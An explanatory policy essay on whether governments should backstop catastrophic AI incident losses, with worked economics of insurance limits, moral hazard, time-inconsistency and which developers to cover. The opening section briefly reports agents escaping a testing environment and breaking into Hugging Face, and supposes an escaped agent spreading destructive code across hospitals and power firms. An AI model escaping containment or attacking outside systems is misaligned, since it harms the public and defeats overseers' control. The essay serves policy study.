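# Government Liability Backstops for Catastrophic AI Incidents: Whom to Cover, and Whether the Limits Would Hold

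## What a government backstop for AI incidents would pay for

Under a government liability backstop, the state covers losses from an incident above what the company responsible and its insurers can pay. The backstop may be set out in a statute, or investors and the public may simply expect the government to step in. The United States has statutory backstops for nuclear accidents, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and for terrorist attacks. For artificial intelligence (AI), the idea mostly concerns frontier developers, the small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. The worry is that one of these models, used by an attacker or acting on its own, could cause far more damage than its developer could pay for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) lists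 hostile use, replication and weapons applications among the dangers that Anthropic described to investors.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that operates software by itself, breaks out of a test and spreads destructive code through a widely used software supplier. Hospitals, payment firms and power companies lose their systems for weeks, some people die, and courts put the harm to third parties at $1 trillion. A smaller breakout has already happened. In July 2026, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and Hugging Face then contained the breach. The $1 trillion figure is an assumption, and nobody has a good estimate. Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) proposes that the federal government have insurers price the most severe AI scenarios,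 as it has long required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

Money for the victims could come from the developer, from its insurers, from a pool that the industry funds, and from the state.

### The developer's own money

Anthropic is a useful model for the developer in this case because it went public in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and it raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to business partners. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company itself received about $79.4 billion from the public offering. If Anthropic has spent none of this money since, it has about $237 billion, or 24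 cents for each dollar of harm.

Victims would probably get less than that, because they would have to share with other creditors. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. In an American bankruptcy, people with damages claims generally rank behind secured lenders and equally with ordinary suppliers and landlords. If suppliers and landlords proved claims of $200 billion, the victims' share of the $237 billion would fall to just under $200 billion.

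A company worth around $2 trillion, as Anthropic was on its first day of trading, could in principle sell new shares to pay a trillion-dollar judgment. But that valuation depends on expected future profits, which the incident would reduce on the same day that it created the debt. Customers might leave, and regulators might order the model off the market. No one knows how much of the value would survive. A smaller developer would run out of money much sooner, while Alphabet, Google's parent, has other businesses to draw on.

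### What insurers will sell

Private insurance adds almost nothing to the $237 billion. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article. Covering the $1 trillion of harm would take 20,000 such policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, puts the top limits among specialist insurers at $25 million to $50 million per customer. It also cites a report that OpenAI has roughly $300 million of coverage in total. That figure is second-hand and best read as an order of magnitude, but even ten times as much would cover only about 0.3 per cent of the harm.

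The shortage exists even though developers are willing to pay for more cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest companies want billions of dollars of cover and have the cash to buy it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in advertising scarcity, but the published limits support his claim.

Insurers hold back because their business depends on losses that strike different customers at different times, so that premiums from all of them can cover the few who have a loss. They also need to know roughly how often a loss will happen and how large it can get. CSIS applies the Berliner criteria, a nine-part test of insurability that the industry has used for decades, and finds that generative AI fails outright on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information, since an insurer cannot see how its customers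 run and govern their models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements, which may be more generous than what they would pay on a claim. It finds that most of the threats resemble risks insurers already know. The only one it judges to be a new kind of insurance problem is the dependence of many businesses on a few underlying models, because a single upstream failure could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once, as in the $1 trillion case.

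Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about itself. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed in October, warned that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic incident, as quoted by the National Law Review. Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and they rarely leave a risk out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes no figure for how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is. Still, the warning is consistent with what insurers offer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully cover even a much smaller loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. The company still carried $1.2 billion of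 the settlement as a liability as of June 30, 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*.

A policy may also not cover the event its buyer fears. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes some AI policies that cover only a declared model in its declared use, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. Neither kind of policy clearly covers an agent that escapes from a test. Stewarts, also a law firm, points out that a developer's cyber policy will not automatically cover an attack by the developer's AI agent on someone else, and that errors-and-omissions cover generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which a claimant would have to prove.

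Insurance exclusions for AI concern the ordinary businesses that use it more than the developers, but they also affect how much of the trillion is left for the developer and the state to pay. A hospital group or a contractor that deployed the agent might have a general liability policy that would pay some of the people it injured. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from such policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes the broadest of them, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CSIS cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages by April 2026.

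It is unclear how widely insurers are applying AI exclusions. Hunton counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of 2026, but calls the rollout limited so far. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the same number but describes the exclusions as "in force". An insurer that has filed an exclusion can choose whether to use it, and the Journal found that American International Group and Chubb are among the companies with this option. The brokerage chief of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and Marsh plans to send clients elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion.

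AI exclusions had not yet spread widely in cyber insurance as of December 2026, according to Stewarts, and typical policies pay a business for the consequences of a break-in whoever or whatever carried it out. So some of the hospitals and payment firms in the $1 trillion case would collect from their own insurers. Insurers also keep introducing new products, mostly at the small end of the market. Cowbell, for example, will sell an AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. None of this raises the limit for a frontier developer by enough to affect the calculations.

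### A pool of developers, and then the state

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Because members would help pay for each other's mistakes, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research.

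A pool of AI developers is attractive more because its members would police each other than because of the money it would provide. If five developers each pledged $20 billion, the $100 billion total would be extraordinary by the standards of the present market, but it would cover a tenth of a $1 trillion harm. A pool also works badly when one event or shared flaw disables or bankrupts several developers at once, since the members who should pay would be the ones in need.

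Because no pool exists, about $760 billion of the trillion-dollar loss would fall on either the victims or the state. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses but introduce it in stages. The Journal reports that some people in the industry have asked for this kind of government help.

### Why an unpayable bill weakens care

Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it may cause, and so liability does not fully deter it. Suppose the developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing the $1 trillion incident, and a testing programme costing $5 billion a year would cut that chance to 1 per cent. The programme would save society an expected $10 billion a year, so it is worth the money. But if the developer's owners can lose at most $240 billion, the programme would save them only an expected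 $2.4 billion a year, which is less than it costs, so they have no financial reason to fund it.

In this example, the gap between $10 billion and $2.4 billion exists before any government acts, because the harm exceeds the money available to pay for it. Liability can discipline a developer only up to what the developer has to lose. This limit matters for current American policy. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

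Moral hazard is a further reduction in care that arises when someone else will bear part of the loss. All insurance creates some. Private insurers counter it with deductibles, premiums that rise with risk, and inspections. The Journal notes that insurers often base AI policies on simulation tests of the model, which serve as a rough audit. A state that covers the loss for free and without conditions has none of these tools.

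### Paying victims, capping liability and rescuing the developer

Whether a backstop creates moral hazard at the developer depends on who gets the money. The state can compensate victims without saving the company. It can pay the hospitals and the bereaved, take over their legal claims, and pursue the developer for every dollar it has. The owners then lose as much as they would have without the backstop.

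A liability cap, by contrast, limits what courts can make the developer pay. Victims bear any losses above the cap unless the state covers them.

A rescue is any favour the government grants after an incident, such as public money or a liability limit, that leaves the developer's owners better off than the law in force at the time would have. A liability cap that Congress enacts the week after the incident is a rescue, but one enacted years earlier is not, because it was already law. Emergency loans and a government purchase of shares at a generous price would also be rescues.

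The table below compares the outcomes for a developer with $240 billion and almost no insurance. The rescue in the last row lets the owners keep half of the $240 billion.

| What the state does | Victims receive | Public cost | Owners lose | Yearly value to owners of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $240bn | $0 | $240bn | $2.4bn |
| Pays victims, lets the developer fail | $1,000bn | $760bn | $240bn | $2.4bn |
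| Caps liability at $50bn, pays nobody | $50bn | $0 | $50bn | $0.5bn |
| Caps liability at $50bn, pays victims | $1,000bn | $950bn | $50bn | $0.5bn |
| Pays victims and rescues the developer | $1,000bn | $880bn | $120bn | $1.2bn |

Full compensation for victims leaves the owners' incentive where it was, too weak but no weaker. The caps and the rescue shrink it. (Compensation can still dull care elsewhere: a hospital group that counts on federal money has less reason to ask hard questions before it deploys an agent.)

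The table probably understates how much incentive a large listed developer has to be careful. Shareholders in a company worth $2 trillion would lose far more than $240 billion if it collapsed, and fear of that loss could make them careful even without the threat of liability. But this also makes a rescue look worse. A rescue preserves the running business and whatever part of the $2 trillion has survived the incident, so owners who expect one can stop fearing their largest loss.

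### Incident losses and data-centre loans

The word "backstop" has a second use in AI policy. The 2025 dispute over a federal guarantee for OpenAI concerned funding for data centres. Under a financing guarantee, the government promises to pay lenders if the developer cannot repay what it borrowed to build. Disappointing revenue could trigger payment even if nobody was harmed, and the guarantee encourages developers to build too much. An incident backstop responds to injury or damage, and its money can go to the injured. The concern is that developers covered by it will test too little.

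One event could still involve both. If the developer in the $1 trillion case had borrowed under a federal guarantee, its bankruptcy would oblige the government to pay the lenders in full, whether or not it also compensated the victims. Officials considering a rescue would have to count that payment as part of the cost of letting the developer fail.

### Whom to cover, and whether the answer would last

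A government that wants to backstop incident losses first has to decide which developers to cover. Universal coverage would be open to every frontier developer, while limited coverage would be open only to a subset that the government names or defines by a rule before any incident. The government might choose the developers whose failure would do the most damage to others, or those that accept inspection and pay a premium.

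The other question is whether that decision would survive an incident. This depends on commitment, which is the government's ability to bind itself to a rule it announces in advance. Economists have studied both questions for banks and natural disasters, but no published formal model seems to cover AI developers, so the theory has to be borrowed from those fields and applied with some care. In the hard case, Congress leaves a developer off the list in 2027, and by 2029 hospitals and payment firms depend on its models. The developer then causes the $1 trillion incident, and the officials in office at the time have to decide whether to let it fail.

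## Why governments pay after a disaster they said they would not pay for

In 2027 the government announces that it will not rescue a developer it has left off its list. The developers then decide how much to spend on testing, security and slower releases. One of them causes the $1 trillion incident. In 2029 the government decides again whether to let that developer fail, and its earlier announcement does not stop it from paying.

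Refusal can be the best policy to announce in 2027 and rescue the best thing to do in 2029, even if the officials want exactly the same things in both years. Suppose a developer has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing the incident, which it can cut to 1 per cent by spending $6 billion a year on care. If the developer fails afterwards, hospitals and payment firms lose its models overnight, which costs the economy $300 billion on top of the original trillion. A rescue prevents this second loss and costs the public $100 billion. (All these numbers are invented, and they replace the ones in the earlier examples.)

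| What the developer expects | What the government does | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refuses | 1% | $19bn |
| Refusal | Rescues | 1% | $17bn |
| Rescue | Refuses | 4% | $52bn |
| Rescue | Rescues | 4% | $44bn |

The last column is the chance of an incident times the total loss, plus the $6 billion cost of taking care if the developer does so. In the table, the developer takes care only if it expects the government to refuse to pay, an assumption that depends on a calculation further down.

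Once the incident has happened, a rescue saves $200 billion, so the government does better by rescuing than by refusing, whatever the developer had expected. It would do best if developers believed its promise to refuse and it then broke that promise. But developers can work out that a rescue will come, so they don't take precautions. Society then pays $44 billion a year, compared with $19 billion if the government could bind itself to refuse.

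### Why good intentions do not solve it

Economists call this time-inconsistency, meaning that the best rule to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to follow after the event. The standard reference, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), gives the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live somewhere else. But they know that protecting the plain will be worth the money once enough houses stand on it, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

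Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at each date, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. They then show in a two-period example that the consistent policy usually differs from the best plan. Let S be social welfare, π₂ the government's decision in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what private parties do in the first and second. In the AI case, π₂ is the rescue and x₁ is the developer's care. An official who decides on π₂ in the second period weighs its effect on welfare from then on. The best plan takes account of one more term:

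∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The part before the bracket is how much the prospect of a rescue changes the developer's care. The bracket is how much that care is worth to society, both directly and through its effect on what people do later. The two policies coincide only if one of these parts is zero, which means that either developers ignore future rescues or their care makes no difference to anyone. By 2029 the developer's care, x₁, can no longer change, so the official has no reason to count the term.

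The official in this account is neither corrupt nor short-sighted. "It is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", Kydland and Prescott write, because such a person considers all the future effects of the decision. But the official has no reason to weigh how the expectation of that decision influenced people earlier. Replacing weak officials with better ones would therefore not help much.

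Developers also don't need to predict the government perfectly. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how officials respond to events. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a plain-language account of the theory, makes the same point about flood relief. The public has watched earlier governments help victims after floods, so a promise to withhold help this time may not persuade anyone.

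Governments do keep some promises, though, such as patents, which are Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everybody copy it, yet hardly anyone proposes cancelling the patent at that point. One likely reason is that a patent gives its holder a right that a court will enforce against the government. A promise not to rescue anyone creates no such right. If Congress broke it, taxpayers and rival developers would lose, but they might have no grounds to sue.

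### Pity for the victims

Officials might pay in 2029 because people are suffering. The economist James Buchanan described the problem with this kind of generosity in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. In an example from ProMarket, a Samaritan gives a man money, hoping he will start to work, but he doesn't. If she stopped giving, he would eventually look after himself, but she would have to watch him go hungry first. Buchanan thought that she needed "strategic courage", the willingness to bear that pain now to encourage better behaviour later, and that most people had become too soft to show it.

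*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to Buchanan's original game and finds that the more altruistic Samaritans are, the less likely they are to withhold help. So the more a government cares about its citizens, the less credible its threat to leave them without help.

A government also has less to gain from refusing aid after a catastrophic AI incident than Buchanan's Samaritan does. The Samaritan can hope to see the man he refuses find work. AI catastrophes might come only once in several decades, so the officials who refused would take all the anger, while their successors would benefit from a more careful industry.

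But Buchanan's story only partly fits the AI case. The man his Samaritan pities is in need because he chose not to work. In the $1 trillion incident, the patients and the bereaved did nothing wrong, and the developer that skimped on testing attracts little pity. The government can pay the patients and still let the developer fail, so pity explains why governments compensate victims but not why anyone would save the developer.

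### Why the developer might be saved too

A government has reason to save the developer because its failure would harm others. Chari and Kehoe (2009), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation*, modeled this for firms in general, with financial crises in mind. A lender finances a manager whose effort it cannot observe. To make the manager work hard, their contract provides for bankruptcy if the results are bad enough. In bankruptcy, the firm's capital moves to a less productive use, and the manager loses a job and a reputation.

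The threat of bankruptcy is useful only until the manager has done the work. After that, bankruptcy just destroys value, and both sides would gain by renegotiating the contract. In the model, they hold back because if a firm renegotiates once, everyone expects it to renegotiate always, and the threat in its later contracts is no longer credible.

The government faces a stronger version of the same temptation. When many bankrupt firms sell their assets at once, prices fall and healthy firms lose money too. A lender ignores this harm when deciding whether to enforce its own contract, but a government that cares about the whole economy takes it into account. A government would therefore step in to undo some contracts that a lender would enforce. Chari and Kehoe conclude that telling governments never to bail firms out is unrealistic, and that regulation before the crisis is needed instead.

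This may apply only partly to AI. The timing is the same, because a developer, like the manager, chooses its level of care before anyone knows whether punishment will follow. The mechanism fits less well. If a single developer with commitments on the scale of Anthropic's went bankrupt and shed its data-centre leases and computing contracts, its suppliers would certainly suffer. But the $300 billion in the table comes from customers losing a service, which a bankruptcy need not cause. American courts often let a bankrupt company keep operating while its creditors wait, so in principle the hospitals could keep using the models even if the old owners lost everything.

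If the government could keep an AI company's models running through a bankruptcy, most of the case for rescuing the owners would disappear; otherwise, officials in 2029 would have a strong argument for rescuing them too. Somebody would have to pay the bills to keep the models running, engineers might leave, and regulators would have to decide whether the model that caused the incident was safe to keep online. Chari and Kehoe (2016) find in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* that orderly resolution powers, which let a government rewrite private contracts, improve on a bailout but are not enough without rules on borrowing and size.

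Reputation is also a weaker restraint for a government here than in the 2009 model. In that model, a government that bails firms out once loses its credibility for good, and the prospect of that loss helps to deter it. Officials in 2029 would know that a rescue would lead every developer to expect another. But the hospitals' systems would be down that week, and the harm from those expectations might not come until long after the officials had left office.

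### What an expected rescue does to one developer

The effect on the developer's care depends on six quantities. Let p0 be the yearly chance of an incident without care and p1 the chance with it. V is the value that the owners lose if the firm fails, b is the share of V that a rescue saves, q is the chance of a rescue as the owners see it, and c is the yearly cost of care. After an incident the owners lose all of V if no rescue comes, and (1 − b) of it if one does, so on average they lose V × (1 − bq). Care reduces the chance of that loss by p0 − p1. It is therefore worth paying for when

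(p0 − p1) × V × (1 − bq) ≥ c

If a firm's owners have $500 billion to lose and a rescue would save 80 per cent of it, the earlier figures of 4 per cent and 1 per cent make the left side $15 billion × (1 − 0.8q). When the owners see no chance of a rescue, care is worth $15 billion a year to them and costs $6 billion, so they pay for it. At an even chance of rescue, care is worth $9 billion and they still pay. At q = 0.75, it is worth the $6 billion it costs. Above that, it is worth less to the owners than it costs, and only $3 billion if rescue is certain.

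So a small suspicion that the government might relent does no harm in this example, because the developer goes on taking exactly the same care. The trouble starts when the owners become fairly confident. How confident they have to be depends on the price of care:

| Yearly cost of care | Care stops paying once the expected chance of rescue exceeds |
|---|---|
| $3bn | Never (it just breaks even if rescue is certain) |
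| $6bn | 75% |
| $9bn | 50% |
| $12bn | 25% |
| $15bn | 0% |

Real developers choose among many separate measures rather than between full care and none, and the formula applies to each measure. Even if they were certain of a rescue, they would still take a measure that costs little and removes a lot of risk. They would first drop the measures that cost a lot relative to the risk they remove, which might include holding a finished model back for months while rivals release theirs.

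In this example, owners have two separate reasons to take too little care. Cutting the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 3 percentage points is worth at least $30 billion a year to society. Owners who expect no rescue would pay up to $15 billion for it, because they cannot lose more than their $500 billion. That $15 billion gap is the judgment-proof problem. Owners who are certain of a rescue would pay only $3 billion. The further $12 billion drop is charity hazard, the tendency to take less care or buy less insurance when expecting relief or rescue.

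The size of the rescue matters as well as its likelihood. If a rescue saved only half of the owners' value, care would still be worth $7.5 billion to owners certain of rescue, so they would pay the $6 billion it costs. A government that cannot credibly refuse to step in may still be able to keep owners careful by making sure they lose heavily in any rescue.

The formula assumes that owners calculate their risks, which they may not do. Kydland and Prescott noted that economists still disputed whether people's forecasts are rational. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several reasons to doubt it in this industry. People tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to overweight them. Founders of start-ups are often overconfident. Managers stay in a post for only a few years, and for a young company the danger that feels most urgent is falling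 behind its rivals. If a developer's managers never think about the 4 per cent chance of disaster, they are not counting on a rescue either, and even a fully credible refusal to provide one would do little to make them more careful. Trout makes a similar point about the federal flood insurance programme, whose pricing problems would probably produce moral hazard if it were not for quirks of human psychology. Charity hazard in AI could therefore be smaller than the formula suggests, but only because developers would be careless even without the prospect of a rescue.

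### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Trout says charity hazard in the AI industry would require harm large enough to trigger an emergency government response. People would also have to see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would be willing, or forced, to prop it up. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI, and the article recommends requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover. The article states that the company did not fund the research.

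Trout considers the harm large enough to meet the condition until someone can rule out the worst risks that experts warn about. He names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and AI agents that cause mass casualties or bring down critical infrastructure, whether on a criminal's orders or because their users lost control. He claims that these could happen but does not estimate how likely they are. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) also points out that a government is judgment-proof against a catastrophe that threatens human survival. Nobody could mount a rescue after one, so the prospect of public money can reduce care only against disasters that leave a government able to pay.

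The industry's importance is less certain. Trout said in 2025 that this condition looked increasingly likely to hold, because administrations of both parties were coming to see AI as critical to the economy and security. He added that many commentators would credit the industry's lobbying for part of this shift.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on how much the economy depends on AI. It reports that over 80 per cent of deployments rely on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. In a worst case it describes, about $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost economic output, because the damage sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Many of its authors work in insurance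 and some work at AI developers, and the report notes that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

These figures suggest that a government would feel it had to act, but they do not show that it would have to save any particular developer. The $100 billion scenario is a warning about a chain of events, with no estimate of its probability. The share of deployments measures how concentrated the market is, not how hard it would be to switch providers. A payment firm that could switch to a rival's model within a day would hardly need its current supplier to be rescued, while a hospital that had built its records system around one model might need months to switch. Trout's condition concerns the whole industry, which could be indispensable even if each company in it were replaceable.

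Governments can also rescue a developer in ways that don't look like a bailout. Trout mentions emergency services to contain an incident, emergency relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts that help the industry recover. All of these can spare the developer costs it would otherwise have borne.

Whether government help benefits the developer's owners depends partly on whether the developer must repay it. If government engineers spend months removing the destructive code from power companies' systems and the law makes the developer repay the government, the owners gain only a faster cleanup. If the government does not charge the developer, the owners receive a subsidy. Relief for victims works in a similar way, but the size of the harm also matters. After a $1 trillion harm, the developer is bankrupt with or without relief, so relief does not change what its owners lose. After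 a $50 billion harm that the developer could have paid in full, the owners keep every dollar of relief that replaces a damages payment and that the state does not recover. Relief for victims may therefore weaken developers' incentive to prevent mid-sized incidents more than their incentive to prevent the largest ones.

Loans and contracts would be the hardest to control. Suppose the Defense Department gives the developer a contract six months after the incident that brings $50 billion more profit than a competitive one would have. That preserves a tenth of the owners' $500 billion. A statute that forbade bailouts might not cover the contract, and officials could defend it as ordinary procurement. Trout calls for research on how often governments give this kind of help when a disaster has a clearly responsible party. His own brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested the government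 gave little of it, although the companies relied on the government's emergency response.

### Backlash instead of rescue, or as well

Trout also gives a reason to expect less charity hazard. A disaster might turn the public and regulators against AI, as Three Mile Island did against American nuclear power. Trout argues that such a backlash would partly rule out a bailout, so the more a developer expects a backlash, the less reason it has to count on help.

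The same government could both rescue an AI developer and crack down on it, because the two responses address different problems at different times. In the first week, officials would be trying to keep hospitals and payment systems running, and they might lend the developer money to do it. Investigations and new licensing laws would take months or years. Congress could even combine the two in one statute, saving the company on condition that it accept inspectors and delay its next model.

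The owners' incentive to take care depends on how much they keep at the end. In the worked example, the rescue saves 80 per cent of $500 billion. If later regulation then takes away 30 per cent of the original value, the owners keep half, and care is worth at least $7.5 billion to them however sure they are of a rescue. Any backlash that costs this developer $100 billion or more makes the $6 billion spent on care worthwhile. So a government could rescue a developer and still leave it with a reason to be careful, if the owners foresee the punishment as clearly as the rescue.

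However, a backlash tends to hurt the whole industry. Trout describes the resulting free-rider problem, in which one careless developer could devastate every developer while its competitors bear most of the cost. If five developers of equal size share the damage equally, new rules must cost the industry $500 billion for the culprit to lose $100 billion, and the other four lose the remaining $400 billion however careful they were. A fine or ban that cost only the culprit $100 billion would restore its incentive to be careful at a fifth of the total cost.

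A government may also be least able to carry out a severe backlash when it is most likely to rescue the company. If hospitals cannot go a week without a developer's models, the government will find it hard to let the company fail, and just as hard to order the models off the market. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, as Trout notes, nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for several years, even though electricity is as essential as any service. Whether a government could do the same to a leading AI model would depend on what alternatives its users had kept.

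## Whom to cover when the government can bind itself

Suppose everyone in 2027 knows the government will follow its announced rule in 2029, whatever has happened by then. Developers on the government's list can count on a rescue after an incident, and the others know they won't get one. The government still has to decide how long to make the list. A longer list costs more public money and leads more developers to take less care, but with a shorter list, the economy loses more AI services when uncovered developers close.

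### Five developers and one common incident

Imagine five frontier developers of similar size that run their models on the same software. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a common incident, in which an attacker exploits a flaw in that software, disables all five developers and bankrupts them. Any developer that the government does not rescue closes for good. Victims receive the same compensation whichever developers survive, so the example leaves that money out. (The numbers are invented, and only those for care carry over from earlier.)

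The value of keeping a developer running depends on how many others are still running. If all five developers closed, hospitals and payment firms would have nothing to switch to. Keeping one running would save the economy $1.5 trillion, because it could take over the most urgent work. It would not have enough computers to serve everyone, so keeping a second would save another $1 trillion. Most customers would then have a supplier, so a third would save only $100 billion more, a fourth $40 billion and a fifth $10 billion. Each rescue costs the public $150 billion.

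Covered developers also become less careful about incidents that they cause alone. As in the earlier calculation, owners who are certain of a rescue stop spending the $6 billion a year that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion incident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. For each covered developer, the extra risk costs society $30 billion a year, or $24 billion after subtracting the $6 billion that the developer saves. Care does not affect the 5 per cent chance of a common incident.

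The table gives the expected yearly costs in billions of dollars. In the last column, the government covers a developer only while inspectors can verify that it is taking care.

| Developers covered | Lost AI services | Public money | Lost care | Total | Total if care is verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 132.5 | 0 | 0 | 132.5 | 132.5 |
| One | 57.5 | 7.5 | 24 | 89 | 65 |
| Two | 7.5 | 15 | 48 | 70.5 | 22.5 |
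| Three | 2.5 | 22.5 | 72 | 97 | 25 |
| Four | 0.5 | 30 | 96 | 126.5 | 30.5 |
| Five | 0 | 37.5 | 120 | 157.5 | 37.5 |

Covering two developers costs the least overall, and covering all five costs more than covering none. Each developer covered adds $31.5 billion a year in costs from rescues and reduced precaution. Covering the first preserves $75 billion a year in AI services and covering the second preserves another $50 billion, but covering the third preserves only $5 billion more.

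The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let p be the yearly chance of a common incident, V the value of keeping one more developer running, R the cost of a rescue and m the net yearly cost of lost care. The government should add the next developer to the list if

p × (V − R) > m

With the figures above, the next developer has to be worth more than $630 billion. If inspectors can verify care, m falls to zero and the developer only has to be worth more than its $150 billion rescue. Covering two developers is still best, but covering more is much less wasteful. Covering all five with verified care costs $37.5 billion a year, about half as much as covering two without it. The government could spend up to $24 billion a year inspecting each covered developer and still be better off. It could also do without inspectors if owners lost enough in any rescue to keep them careful, as described earlier.

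The table leaves out rescues after incidents that strike a single developer. With the other four still running, the fifth is worth only $10 billion, so a $150 billion rescue would waste most of the money. A careless covered developer would need such a rescue in 4 per cent of years, which adds $6 billion a year for each developer covered. Covering two would then cost about $83 billion, compared with $95 billion for one and $115 billion for three. Two also remains the cheapest number if inspectors verify care.

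A government that could bind itself perfectly would refuse these rescues. It would cover two developers against common incidents and no developer against incidents of its own making. The two would then still have a full incentive to take care, and the cost would fall to about $22.5 billion without any inspectors. In practice, the government might struggle to tell which incidents are common, since destructive code that escapes from one developer could disable the others. Developers would also gain by sharing suppliers with their rivals, so that any failure would be a common one.

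### When another number is cheapest

The best number to cover depends heavily on the chance of a common incident, which nobody knows. Without verified care, covering two is cheapest only if that chance is above about 2.8 per cent a year. Covering one is cheapest between 1.8 and 2.8 per cent, and covering none is cheapest below 1.8 per cent. A government that expects a common incident about once a century should therefore cover nobody, unless it can inspect them.

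The cost of lost care is uncertain too. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that companies may take excessive risks or cut corners on safety if critical sectors' dependence on them protects them from failure. It calls the evidence for this effect mixed and notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. In the example, though, two remains the best number of developers to cover for any net cost of lost care up to $42.5 billion per developer.

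Even with a guaranteed rescue, a covered developer would keep taking the precautions that its customers will pay for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that use an AI model bear safety-related costs, so its provider can charge them more if the model is safer. But the developer would drop precautions that mainly protect strangers, such as patients at a hospital that never bought its model but is attacked by its escaped agent.

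The answer changes if customers cannot switch developers. Suppose that each developer's customers have systems that work only with its models, and that keeping each of the five developers running is worth $530 billion, for the same total of $2.65 trillion. Without verified care, covering nobody is now cheapest, because each developer falls below the $630 billion threshold. With verified care, the government should cover all five. The case for a short list therefore depends on a few surviving developers being able to take over most of the work, which would require enough computers and customer software that can run on a different model.

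The table also counts all $150 billion of each rescue as a loss. Some of it would pass from taxpayers to the developer's creditors and owners, which makes the country poorer only through the harm done by higher taxes. If a rescue's true cost were only $45 billion, the government should cover three developers when it can verify care, but still only two when it can't.

### What a short list does to competition

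Being on the list is worth a great deal to a developer's owners. If they have $500 billion to lose and a rescue would save 80 per cent of it, being on the list makes them $27 billion a year better off. Off the list, they lose an expected $25 billion a year to common incidents and $5 billion to incidents of their own, and they spend $6 billion on care, for a total of $36 billion. On the list, they lose an expected $9 billion a year and spend nothing on care.

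Lenders to covered developers are better off too. If lenders to an uncovered developer would recover only 40 cents on the dollar after a common incident, they need about 3 percentage points more interest each year to make up for the risk. An uncovered developer with $100 billion of debt would pay about $3 billion a year more than a covered rival with the same debt. This is an inference from how lending works, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI developers.

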